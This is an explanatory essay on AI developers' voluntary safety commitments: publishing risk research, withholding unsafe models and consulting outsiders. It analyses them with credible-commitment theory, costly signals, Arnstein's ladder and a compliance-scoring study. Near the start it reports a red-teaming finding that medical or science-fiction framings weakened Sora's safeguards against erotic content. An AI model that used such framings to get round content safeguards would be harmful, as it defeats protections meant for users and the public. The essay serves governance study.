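# AI developers' promises to the public: sharing risk research, withholding unsafe models and consulting outsiders before release

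## What AI developers have promised the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2018, and mostly since 2023, these companies ("developers" for short) have publicly promised to share what they learn about risk, to withhold models that they cannot make safe, and to involve people from outside the company before a release. No law required these promises, so people in the field call them voluntary commitments.

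Risk research investigates what harm a model could do, how likely that harm is and what reduces it. Developers do much of it in-house, but they also use external red-teaming, in which people from outside the company try to make a model misbehave. For example, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), red-teamers in nine countries worked on Sora, the company's video generator, from September to December 2024 and tested more than 15,000 generations. They found, among other things, that prompts with a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the safeguards against erotic content, and OpenAI then added more safeguards.

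A system card, like the one for Sora, is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. A safety framework is a developer's more general published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are based on thresholds. In OpenAI's, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of the frameworks by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, includes that passage. In its December 2025 update, METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks.

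The three promises are best considered separately, because a developer can keep one and break another. It might publish an honest and thorough system card for a model that it should never have released, or hold a model back and tell nobody why. It might also invite a dozen charities to a workshop in the week before a launch, when nothing they said could alter it. Consultation before release means asking outsiders while their answer could still change the model or the product, so such a workshop would not count in any useful sense. These outsiders include academics, technical experts, civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, unions and charities) and creators (people who make art, film, music, writing or online video for a living).

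When OpenAI republished the White House commitments of 2023 as its own, Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, described them as "specific and concrete practices". Readers can check that description by asking of any one sentence who must do what, by when, and what would count as a breach. If nothing would count as a breach, the sentence may still express a sincere intention, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept it. Researchers who later scored the signatories first turned the eight White House commitments into 30 narrower indicators. The texts to check in this way are OpenAI's Charter of 2018, two lists of commitments that the White House published in 2023, and the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The later White House Accord, of September 2026, concerns oversight inside the companies.

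### Sharing risk research

OpenAI's Charter forecasts how the company's publishing will change, which is weaker than the promise to publish safety research that readers could easily take it for. OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research at the time. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its usual publishing and to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". That statement might still be true if OpenAI published no safety research for a year, because it predicts that sharing such research will become more important, not that OpenAI will share it.

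Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed to doing the research that would make advanced AI safe and to "driving the broad adoption of such research across the AI community". This implies some publishing, since others can hardly adopt research they have not seen, but OpenAI set no date or amount and did not define adoption. Eight years later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out new principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change" but included nothing about publishing safety research. He also did not mention the Charter, so readers cannot tell from his text whether its commitment still stands.

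The White House commitments are more definite. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The sixth is the firmest on sharing. In it, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report must include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on matters such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A major release with no report would be a breach. The commitment sets no deadline, though a report should presumably appear at about the time of the release.

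The companies promised to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities in their reports only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible. A finding left out of a report is much harder for outsiders to notice than a missing report. The exception has a decent justification, since a full account of how a model helps someone culture a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But a company can also use it to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which kind of finding was withheld.

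The second commitment is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", with no point at which that work must be complete. The firmest part is a promise to establish or join a forum for safety standards. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, five days after the announcement. Amazon and Meta joined later, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025. Under the 2023 wording, the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information, so the companies could keep this promise even if the forum's members shared nothing with each other. Civil society is mentioned only at the end, where the companies undertake to engage with it, along with governments and academia, "as appropriate". The commitment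 doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the companies decide.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists their promises under the same eight headings, with some extra qualifiers. One is that information sharing must be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The exception for contractual obligations is broad, because a company helps write its own contracts.

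The September signatories also changed the scope of the commitments, widening it in one respect. The July commitments that concern particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean either July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means the day of release, a company slightly behind the leader could release model after model without those commitments applying to any of them. The September commitments use the company's own most advanced model as the standard, which closes that gap for the companies that signed them.

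The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet summarizing the commitments, says that the eight companies "commit to sharing information across the industry and with governments, civil society, and academia". It omits the qualifiers "work toward" and "as appropriate", so anyone who read only this summary would think the companies had made a slightly stronger promise than they had.

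The Seoul commitments date from 21 May 2024. The sixteen initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai, which was the only frontier developer from China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In the seventh of the eight paragraphs in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where openness would increase the danger or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* singled out this exception as a limit on the whole promise. It does limit the promise, because each company weighs its own commercial loss against the benefit to everyone else. Companies should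 still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but again only "as appropriate".

Some vagueness was probably unavoidable in 2024. The signatories cited the "evolving state of the science", and a very exact rule might have aged badly. But their promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" could have been much more specific. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could tell the public or trusted partners before a large training run begins: the expected start and end dates, the expected amount of computation, what is in the training data (biological sequences, for instance), how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will come near a risk threshold. A promise to disclose expected training dates, for example, would be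 unambiguous, but no company made one at Seoul.

### Withholding unsafe models

The White House list of July 2023 opens with a statement that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them", but none of the eight commitments that follow is a promise to withhold a model. Ee and O'Brien noticed this within weeks. The companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release, whether senior staff had to see the results first, or whether outside experts would test the version to be released rather than an earlier one that could still change in training. Under the list, a company could run every test, get alarming results, report what it thought responsible to report, and still release the model.

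Companies jointly made the second promise in the Seoul text, which contains the strongest sentence in any of these documents. "In the extreme", the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quotes the same words. Short of that extreme, the companies agreed to continue development and deployment "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

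Each signatory must therefore refrain from building or releasing a model once it finds that it cannot reduce the risk enough. This clearly answers two of the test's questions, but a breach would be hard to establish. Each company sets its own thresholds, though it should do so "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The company also makes the assessment. To show that a developer had broken this promise, an outsider would need a published threshold precise enough to apply, the test results, and some reason to distrust the company's reading of them. The signatories accepted in a closing definition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not promise to let anyone else make that assessment.

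A further gap, which may matter more, is that the signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve in the future", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A developer whose model exceeds its threshold can therefore keep its promise either by lowering the risk or by moving the threshold and explaining why.

On the day of the Seoul announcement, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would not release a new model above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back to "Medium". Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept to this rule if they trusted the score. OpenAI restated the rule in its February 2025 update, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company changed it in April 2025. The wording of the Seoul commitments does not forbid such a change.

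The companies were supposed to turn the general promise into specific ones in their safety frameworks, but they did so unevenly. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain both, although the Seoul commitment covers both building and releasing models. Cohere's contains neither. Some wording is also less binding. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Meta would break that commitment if it continued development, but xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to think of anything xAI could do that would violate that wording.

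The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This is the easiest of their promises to check because it specifies who must do what, and by when. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed seven signatories without a framework in March 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. 01.AI, MiniMax and Nvidia had joined just the week before the summit (MLex, 2025), so their lateness means little, but the other four had had nine months. By December 2025 Nvidia had published a framework, and METR still listed the remaining six as having none.

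Anyone could establish all of that without inside access, but it doesn't show whether the twelve published frameworks are any good or whether the companies follow them. The promises that outsiders can check this way tend to be about paperwork, while the public presumably cares about whether companies withhold dangerous models. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the official press release and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

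### Involving outsiders before release

All the signatories of 2023 promised external red-teaming. The July text commits them to "drawing on independent domain experts" for "all major public releases of new models within scope", so a major release that no outsider had tested would be a breach. But the promise is narrow, because the companies set no minimum number of testers or length of testing and did not undertake to act on the findings. Giving one biologist access for an afternoon would arguably satisfy the promise. OpenAI has gone well beyond that. It reported more than 70 external experts for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, and its February 2025 update mentions civil society organisations among the members of its red-teaming network.

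Red-teaming also covers only part of what people usually mean by involvement. Red-teamers try to break a model, mostly in ways the developer has laid out. A union or a press-freedom group might want to ask whether the product should exist in that form, and red-teaming gives them no way to raise that question with anyone who has the power to answer it.

The companies came closer to the broader idea in the eighth paragraph of their Seoul commitments. They promised to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. A developer that answered all three parts seriously would have to disclose who, apart from its own staff, checks its conduct.

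The promise on consulting outsiders only requires a developer to explain how, "if at all", it involves them. A developer that wrote "we involve nobody" would have kept it, and one that gave no explanation or a false one would have broken it. The commitment has no date of its own and doesn't require the involvement to come before a release. The companies jointly committed to less on this promise than on the other two, which is awkward because this one gives outsiders a chance to influence the others.

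Individual companies have used warmer language. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, quotes OpenAI on giving people who use or are affected by products like ChatGPT a say in the rules that govern them. Altman wrote in 2026 of the need to ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes", not only by AI laboratories. He did not specify which decisions are key or who would run the processes. These statements of belief may well be sincere, but they do not meet any part of the test.

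### Where creators and journalists appear

The companies did not name journalists, artists, performers or writers in either of the White House lists or in the Seoul commitments. Some of these people would fall under "civil society" (an actors' union does), and all of them are part of "the public". The fifth White House commitment, on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-made pictures and sound, is relevant to their work but gives them no part in deciding anything. According to Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023), when the second group of companies signed in September 2023, Adobe was urging them to support a separate bill, the FAIR Act, to protect people's rights in their digital likenesses. The pledge did not include that protection.

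At least one multi-company text does address these groups. In February 2023 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, issued guidelines on AI-generated media after consulting more than 50 organisations. MIT Technology Review's *How to create, release, and share generative AI responsibly* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC were among the first ten signatories. The recommendations in that report concern openness about synthetic content, not a right to be consulted before OpenAI releases a model. They apply to those who make and distribute such content as well as those who build the tools, so the BBC took on duties of its own by signing.

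Promises to consult outsiders appear mainly in announcements of products that can imitate a voice or make a film. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can copy a speaker's voice from a 15-second sample. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company wrote that it was talking to partners in government, media, entertainment, education and civil society "to ensure we are incorporating their feedback as we build". This is much nearer to consultation before release than anything promised at Seoul, because it names the groups and refers to feedback during development. Outsiders can still check little of it, because OpenAI did not identify the media or entertainment partners or name a change that any of them had brought about. It had also first developed the model in late 2022. A later OpenAI post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works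 and our safety research*, repeats the sentence about partners almost word for word.

OpenAI also wrote that it would preview the voice model but not release it widely, "in line with" its approach to safety and its voluntary commitments. The commitments then in force, from July 2023, contain no promise to withhold anything, so OpenAI was treating them as stricter than they are.

In February 2024 OpenAI announced that it would be "engaging policymakers, educators and artists" about its video generator, Sora. A month later, OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), a post of first impressions, described the company's work with artists and filmmakers as learning how the tool might "aid in their creative process". This is closer to market research than to the study of risk, though the two are not always separable. The system card of December 2024 shows that artists also influenced a decision to loosen a visible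 safeguard. They had told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, and OpenAI let paying users download videos without one, while keeping a hidden marker of origin in the file.

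## What makes such a promise believable: theory

A developer that promises to withhold unsafe models makes the promise before building them and decides afterwards whether to keep it. By then a release may be worth far more than anyone expected, and few people outside the company can see the test results. Even if its leaders were sincere when they made the promise, outsiders want to know what the company will do later, under pressures those leaders may not have felt yet.

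Economists and political scientists study this as the problem of credible commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. Game theorists also require, as Patell and Guest explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), that others believe the commitment because keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. By that stricter standard, everyone could believe a well-liked company's promise without it being credible.

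### Why a sincere promise can fail

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They identify two difficulties that also apply fairly well to AI developers. One is "power shift". A promise that suits a party's incentives today may not survive once that party has grown much stronger, because it would gain more from breaking the promise and the old penalties would look small. The other is "type shift", in which new people take charge or the same people come to want different things.

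For a developer, the power shift is largely about money. A more capable model may bring in more revenue, so a company loses more if its transparency promises force it to delay a release, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out in comments on a Californian working group's draft report (CDT, 2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, adds pressure from shareholders and concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. That goes too far if enforcement means only the law, since customers and staff can also penalise a company for breaking its promise.

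Recent events are consistent with the theory. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, reported that the largest developers had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards already in place, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*. But the companies could also have weakened their commitments because they learned that their early rules were bad.

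A developer with the best model in the world still has to deal with courts, customers and employees. The comparison with states is therefore too pessimistic in one respect, because Patell and Guest's worry is that a state with an overwhelming advantage might stop caring what other states could do to it.

However, these groups can only punish what they notice. Most outside assessments of developers rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Such assessments can easily miss an alarming result that a company left out of its system card.

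### Four kinds of costly signal

Outsiders can partly judge whether a promise is sincere by asking what a company that didn't mean it would lose by making it. A costly signal is a statement or act that would be damaging to an insincere sender, so sending it reveals something about the sender's intentions. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

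Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of costly signal, drawn from the work of Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek classified costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. The examples in the last column are from Imbrie, Daniels and Toner.

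| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of the cost by keeping the promise | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

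The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 are attempts at tying hands. Signing them required almost no sacrifice, but a company that breaks them faces embarrassment and lost trust. This works only if people can recognise a breach, so Meta's firm wording on halting development tied its hands a little, while xAI's looser wording did not. People must also care about the breach. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if the country gained from it, and shareholders may well feel the same about a promise to the public.

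Sunk costs are weaker evidence of commitment than they seem. A testing laboratory costs the same whether the company acts on its findings or ignores them, so the expense gives the company no new reason to keep a promise. The spending could still reveal intentions if only a sincere company would pay for it, but an insincere company also benefits from a reputation for safety, which attracts customers and may keep regulators away. Patell and Guest make the equivalent argument about aggressive states, which have strong reason to pay for an appearance of restraint while they wait. The laboratory does show that the company is able to run the tests.

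Instalment costs have a similar weakness, and the company may also stop paying them. In Quek's example of a nuclear base in an allied country, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it each year is an instalment cost. He argues that a sender that can stop paying may also need to tie its hands before anyone will believe the payments will continue. A developer that funds outside verification every year is in that position, though the verifiers would notice if the money stopped. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also class Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot as an instalment cost. The company accepted a loss of revenue by holding Claude back until a competitor had released something similar.

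Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The government pays for the shelters at once, but they make war less costly if it carries out its threat to fight. Research into interpretable models could work similarly, because a developer that understands its models can meet its own safety requirements more cheaply. Patell and Guest discuss a more direct version, in which a state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word. A developer could in principle do the same with cash.

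Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. These results suggest that low-cost public pledges may not be very convincing, though people may judge a company's safety promise differently from a fictional threat of war. The experiments also measured what people believed, and a signal can persuade people without changing what the sender later does.

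### Verifiable claims

Better evidence can make a promise more believable even if the company pays nothing extra to make it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers should make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument, even without proof. Its 59 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google as well as academics, so this was partly a criticism from within the industry. The paper observed that air passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that surround flying, rather than on an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety.

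Brundage and colleagues list the sort of claims that developers make, from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor with access to the records could check the data claim. Before anyone could check the promise about society's interests, someone would have to divide it into smaller claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing this with a method from the nuclear and aviation industries called claims, arguments and evidence, in which an engineer states a claim, gives the evidence for it, and explains how the evidence supports the claim.

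A developer might claim, for instance, that artists influenced the design of its video generator. This claim has three parts: the artists used a version of the generator before the company settled the design, they asked for a particular change, and the company made the change because they asked. Dated access logs would support the first part, and the artists' own notes would support the second. The third is harder to support because the company might have planned the change anyway, but an internal record of its plans from before the consultation would help.

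Timing matters for other promises too. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* recommends that companies state before training which internal and external teams will test a model and what support they will get. Outsiders can then compare the plan with what happened. A company that describes its testing only afterwards can leave out whatever it failed to do.

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish because it contains trade secrets or would help someone misuse a model. For those cases, Brundage and colleagues proposed giving third-party auditors privileged access to check and report whether the company's claims were accurate. They left open who would pay. Six years later, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers could still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. An auditor whose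 work the company can influence in these ways is better than none, but a favourable report from one deserves less weight.

Brundage and colleagues also hoped that verifiable claims would discourage a "race to the bottom", in which developers cut corners because they suspect their competitors of doing so. They added that verification would not be enough on its own. Some important claims cannot be verified, and exposing a broken promise does little good if the company loses nothing as a result.

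### When breaking a promise pays

A small calculation shows how detection and loss work together. Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that fails a certain safety test, and its newest model has just failed. All the figures that follow are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Releasing the model anyway would gain the company 400. If outsiders found out, it would lose 1,000 in customers, contracts and staff. Keeping the promise pays only if

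chance of detection × loss when caught > gain from breaking the promise.

With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. That is less than 400, so a company that cared only about money would release the model. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is 500, so the company would do better to hold the model back. The break-even point is a 40% chance of detection.

In this inequality, a power shift is a rise in the gain from breaking the promise. If the model turns out to be worth 900, the chance of detection has to exceed 90%. If it is worth more than 1,000, even certain detection won't deter the developer. Legal penalties can raise the loss, and so can a deposit. If the developer had placed 500 in escrow and would forfeit it when caught, the total loss would be 1,500, and a 30% chance of detection would be enough to deter a breach worth less than 450 (0.3 × 1,500 = 450).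 Money already spent, such as 200 on a laboratory last year, is on neither side of the inequality. It matters only if it changes the gain, the loss or the chance of detection, for example by producing written results that an employee could leak.

Vague wording, such as a promise to share findings "as appropriate", brings the chance of detecting a breach close to zero. A company that openly raises its threshold before the release, as the Seoul text allows, reduces the loss instead. No outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance.

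The inequality leaves out conviction. Some leaders would keep a promise at a loss because they think releasing a dangerous model is wrong, but the inequality predicts that they would break it. However, outsiders cannot observe conviction directly, and a company may lose it when those leaders leave. The inequality also assumes that companies break promises deliberately, but a developer might break one by accident if it misreads its own test results.

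Employees can also influence whether a company keeps its promise. An employee who objects to breaking it may persuade management to keep it, or may resign or tell a journalist, which raises both the chance that the breach is detected and the company's loss from it. Brundage and colleagues noted that for this to work, employees need to know what the company is developing, feel able to raise concerns, and have managers who take them seriously. A company may have good security reasons for letting only a small team see the results of dangerous-capability tests, but doing so also reduces the number of people who could object.

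Of the things this calculation leaves out, rivals' moves are the hardest to add. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow. A rival's release could reduce or increase the temptation to break a promise, because it leaves less of the market to win, but the public may also be less shocked by the second unsafe model than by the first. If the gain falls from 400 to 250 and the loss from 1,000 to 500, the break-even chance of detection rises from 40% to 50%, so the temptation grows. These numbers are invented, and others would give the opposite result. The calculation is useful for asking what a new law, audit or deposit would change, but much less useful for predicting what a particular company will do.

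### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

A developer can keep a promise to consult outsiders, and be seen to keep it, while ignoring everything they say. The calculation doesn't account for this. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the act it is supposed to indicate. Consultation is quite fakeable, because a photograph of a workshop doesn't show whether anyone acted on the discussion.

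The standard theory of public participation comes from town planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. The paper discusses federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, exist to "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called degrees of tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

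Consultation is only the fourth of eight rungs on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. She accepted that asking for people's opinions could be a legitimate step, but thought it "a sham" without other forms of participation, because nothing assured people that anyone would act on their answers. She argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. She illustrated this with a French student poster that conjugates "participate" but replaces "they participate" with "they profit."

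Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, brought this criticism to AI. They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents slight or exploitative involvement as real participation, and they distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People whose data trains a model without consent or payment are doing work. A one-off focus group on users' preferences is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether and how to build a model. By these standards, nearly everything developers have promised is consultation at best.

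The main reply is that limited consultation can still find faults. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American office-technology companies brought users into the design process to improve quality and save time and money. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), customers got somewhat better products, but the users who took part did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power. Both sides can therefore cite this example. Brundage and colleagues argue for red-teaming on similar grounds, saying that developers often fail to anticipate the risks of their own systems and that outsiders may find it easier to think like an attacker. Sora's red-teamers ranked low on Arnstein's ladder of participation, yet OpenAI added safeguards because of what they found.

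The disagreement is mostly about what consultation is for. If the aim is to find faults, a developer can do useful work while giving outsiders little or no control over the decision, though it will tend to find the faults it asked people to look for. If the aim is to give affected people a say in whether a product should exist, the developer has to share some of that control.

The ladder also fits AI imperfectly. A neighbourhood's residents can elect a committee, but a frontier model affects people in many countries who have no common body to represent them. Sloane and colleagues stress that participation depends on a particular context, whereas the industry wants products that work at scale in any context. A higher rung is also not always better. Few people, for example, would want a public vote on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. It is therefore more useful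 to ask about the details of a consultation than to give it a single rank.

### Six questions for judging a consultation

The theory suggests six questions. The first five concern the conditions that give outsiders a chance of influence, and the last concerns the result.

1. When did it take place? Arnstein observed that people have little opportunity to influence a programme if they learn of it late in the planning. The dates to compare are those on which the consultation began, the developer settled the design, and the product came out. A week before launch, a tester may still get a filter adjusted, but it is too late to question the training data.

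2. Who chose the participants? Arnstein's example of placation was a few "handpicked" members on an official body. A developer that invites only artists who already like its product will hear mainly about features. An open call or nominations from a union would be better, and at the least the developer can publish the names. Brundage and colleagues did so for the workshop behind their own paper, and admitted that fewer than a third of the participants were women and that low-income communities were under-represented.

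3. What could they see? Participants who have only a demonstration and a slide deck can comment on little else. Useful access might include the version intended for release, earlier test results, and the safeguards both on and off. The developer may have to restrict some of this for security, but it can disclose what it restricted.

4. Could they publish? If participants need the developer's permission to speak, the public will hear mostly from the satisfied ones. A delay while the company repairs a dangerous flaw is reasonable. A permanent veto over criticism is much harder to justify, and it removes one of the few ways in which outsiders could detect a broken promise.

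5. Did the developer pay them? Sloane and colleagues want companies to recognise design participation as work, and *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) repeats the worry that people contribute to AI systems with little or no value in return. Unpaid consultation also favours those who can afford the time. But people who hope for another contract may soften their criticism, so it matters whether the fee, or the next invitation, depends on what they say.

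6. What changed because of them? The best answer identifies a request, the decision that followed and the reason for it. A developer may be right to reject advice, and a list of rejected proposals with reasons would be good evidence that it had considered them. A statement that feedback was "valuable" is evidence of very little. Even a real change needs some care, because a company can credit its advisers with something it had already decided to do.

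## Scoring developers on what they publish

Outsiders can check a broad promise by splitting it into narrow questions and looking for the answers in what the company has published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 2023 White House commitments, scoring the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

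The researchers turned phrases from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming and whether it protects children. Applying these to 16 companies gave 480 cases to score. The researchers counted only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every case separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 cases (about 76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

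The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI finished one indicator ahead of Anthropic (80%). The order of companies with scores that close means little. The differences between commitments were larger.

| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
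| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% for watermarking is misleading because companies whose main models produce no pictures or sound got all four points by default. Leaving out that commitment would hardly change Anthropic's score, which would be 77%, but it would lower Inflection's from 37% to 27%.

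Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average of 17% for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it, but their detailed results give 23%. A similar default seems to explain the difference. The researchers gave Palantir all three points because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The average is 23% with those points and 17% if Palantir gets zeros. Either figure is the lowest of the eight averages.

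### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public proof that satisfied them, so a company can get a zero even if it kept its promise. Google, for example, got a zero on protecting model weights because it had published nothing specific about how it secured those of Gemini, its main model. It would be very surprising if Google had left them unprotected.

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish evidence. The companies could keep the others without disclosing anything, and they sometimes had good reason to do so, since a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that each of the three indicators on weight security was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it ran a programme against insider threats. Its competitors could therefore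 probably have disclosed more than they did.

Zeros for public reporting are stronger evidence of a breach, because the companies promised to publish the missing document. The commitment requires them to report the results of their adversarial testing. Amazon, Google and Meta described their testing but did not give the results, so they got a zero. Even these omissions may not be breaches, because all three companies signed the narrower July 2023 version, which may not cover the flagship models that the researchers scored.

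A point for external red-teaming also doesn't necessarily mean that a developer's models received more outside scrutiny than those of a developer that got a zero. Cohere and Nvidia each got the point by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models and Salesforce had run two external exercises, but both got a zero because they gave too little detail.

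### Research and information sharing

The seventh commitment is to prioritise research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". Wang and colleagues divided it into four indicators. Twelve of the 16 companies got the point for advancing AI safety research, eleven for protecting children and ten for advancing privacy. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which deal with the abuse of a product.

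To earn the point for having a trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google's team carried out reviews before launches, and Inflection's could block malicious users. OpenAI did not earn the point because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but did not mention a trust and safety team. The difference may be partly one of naming.

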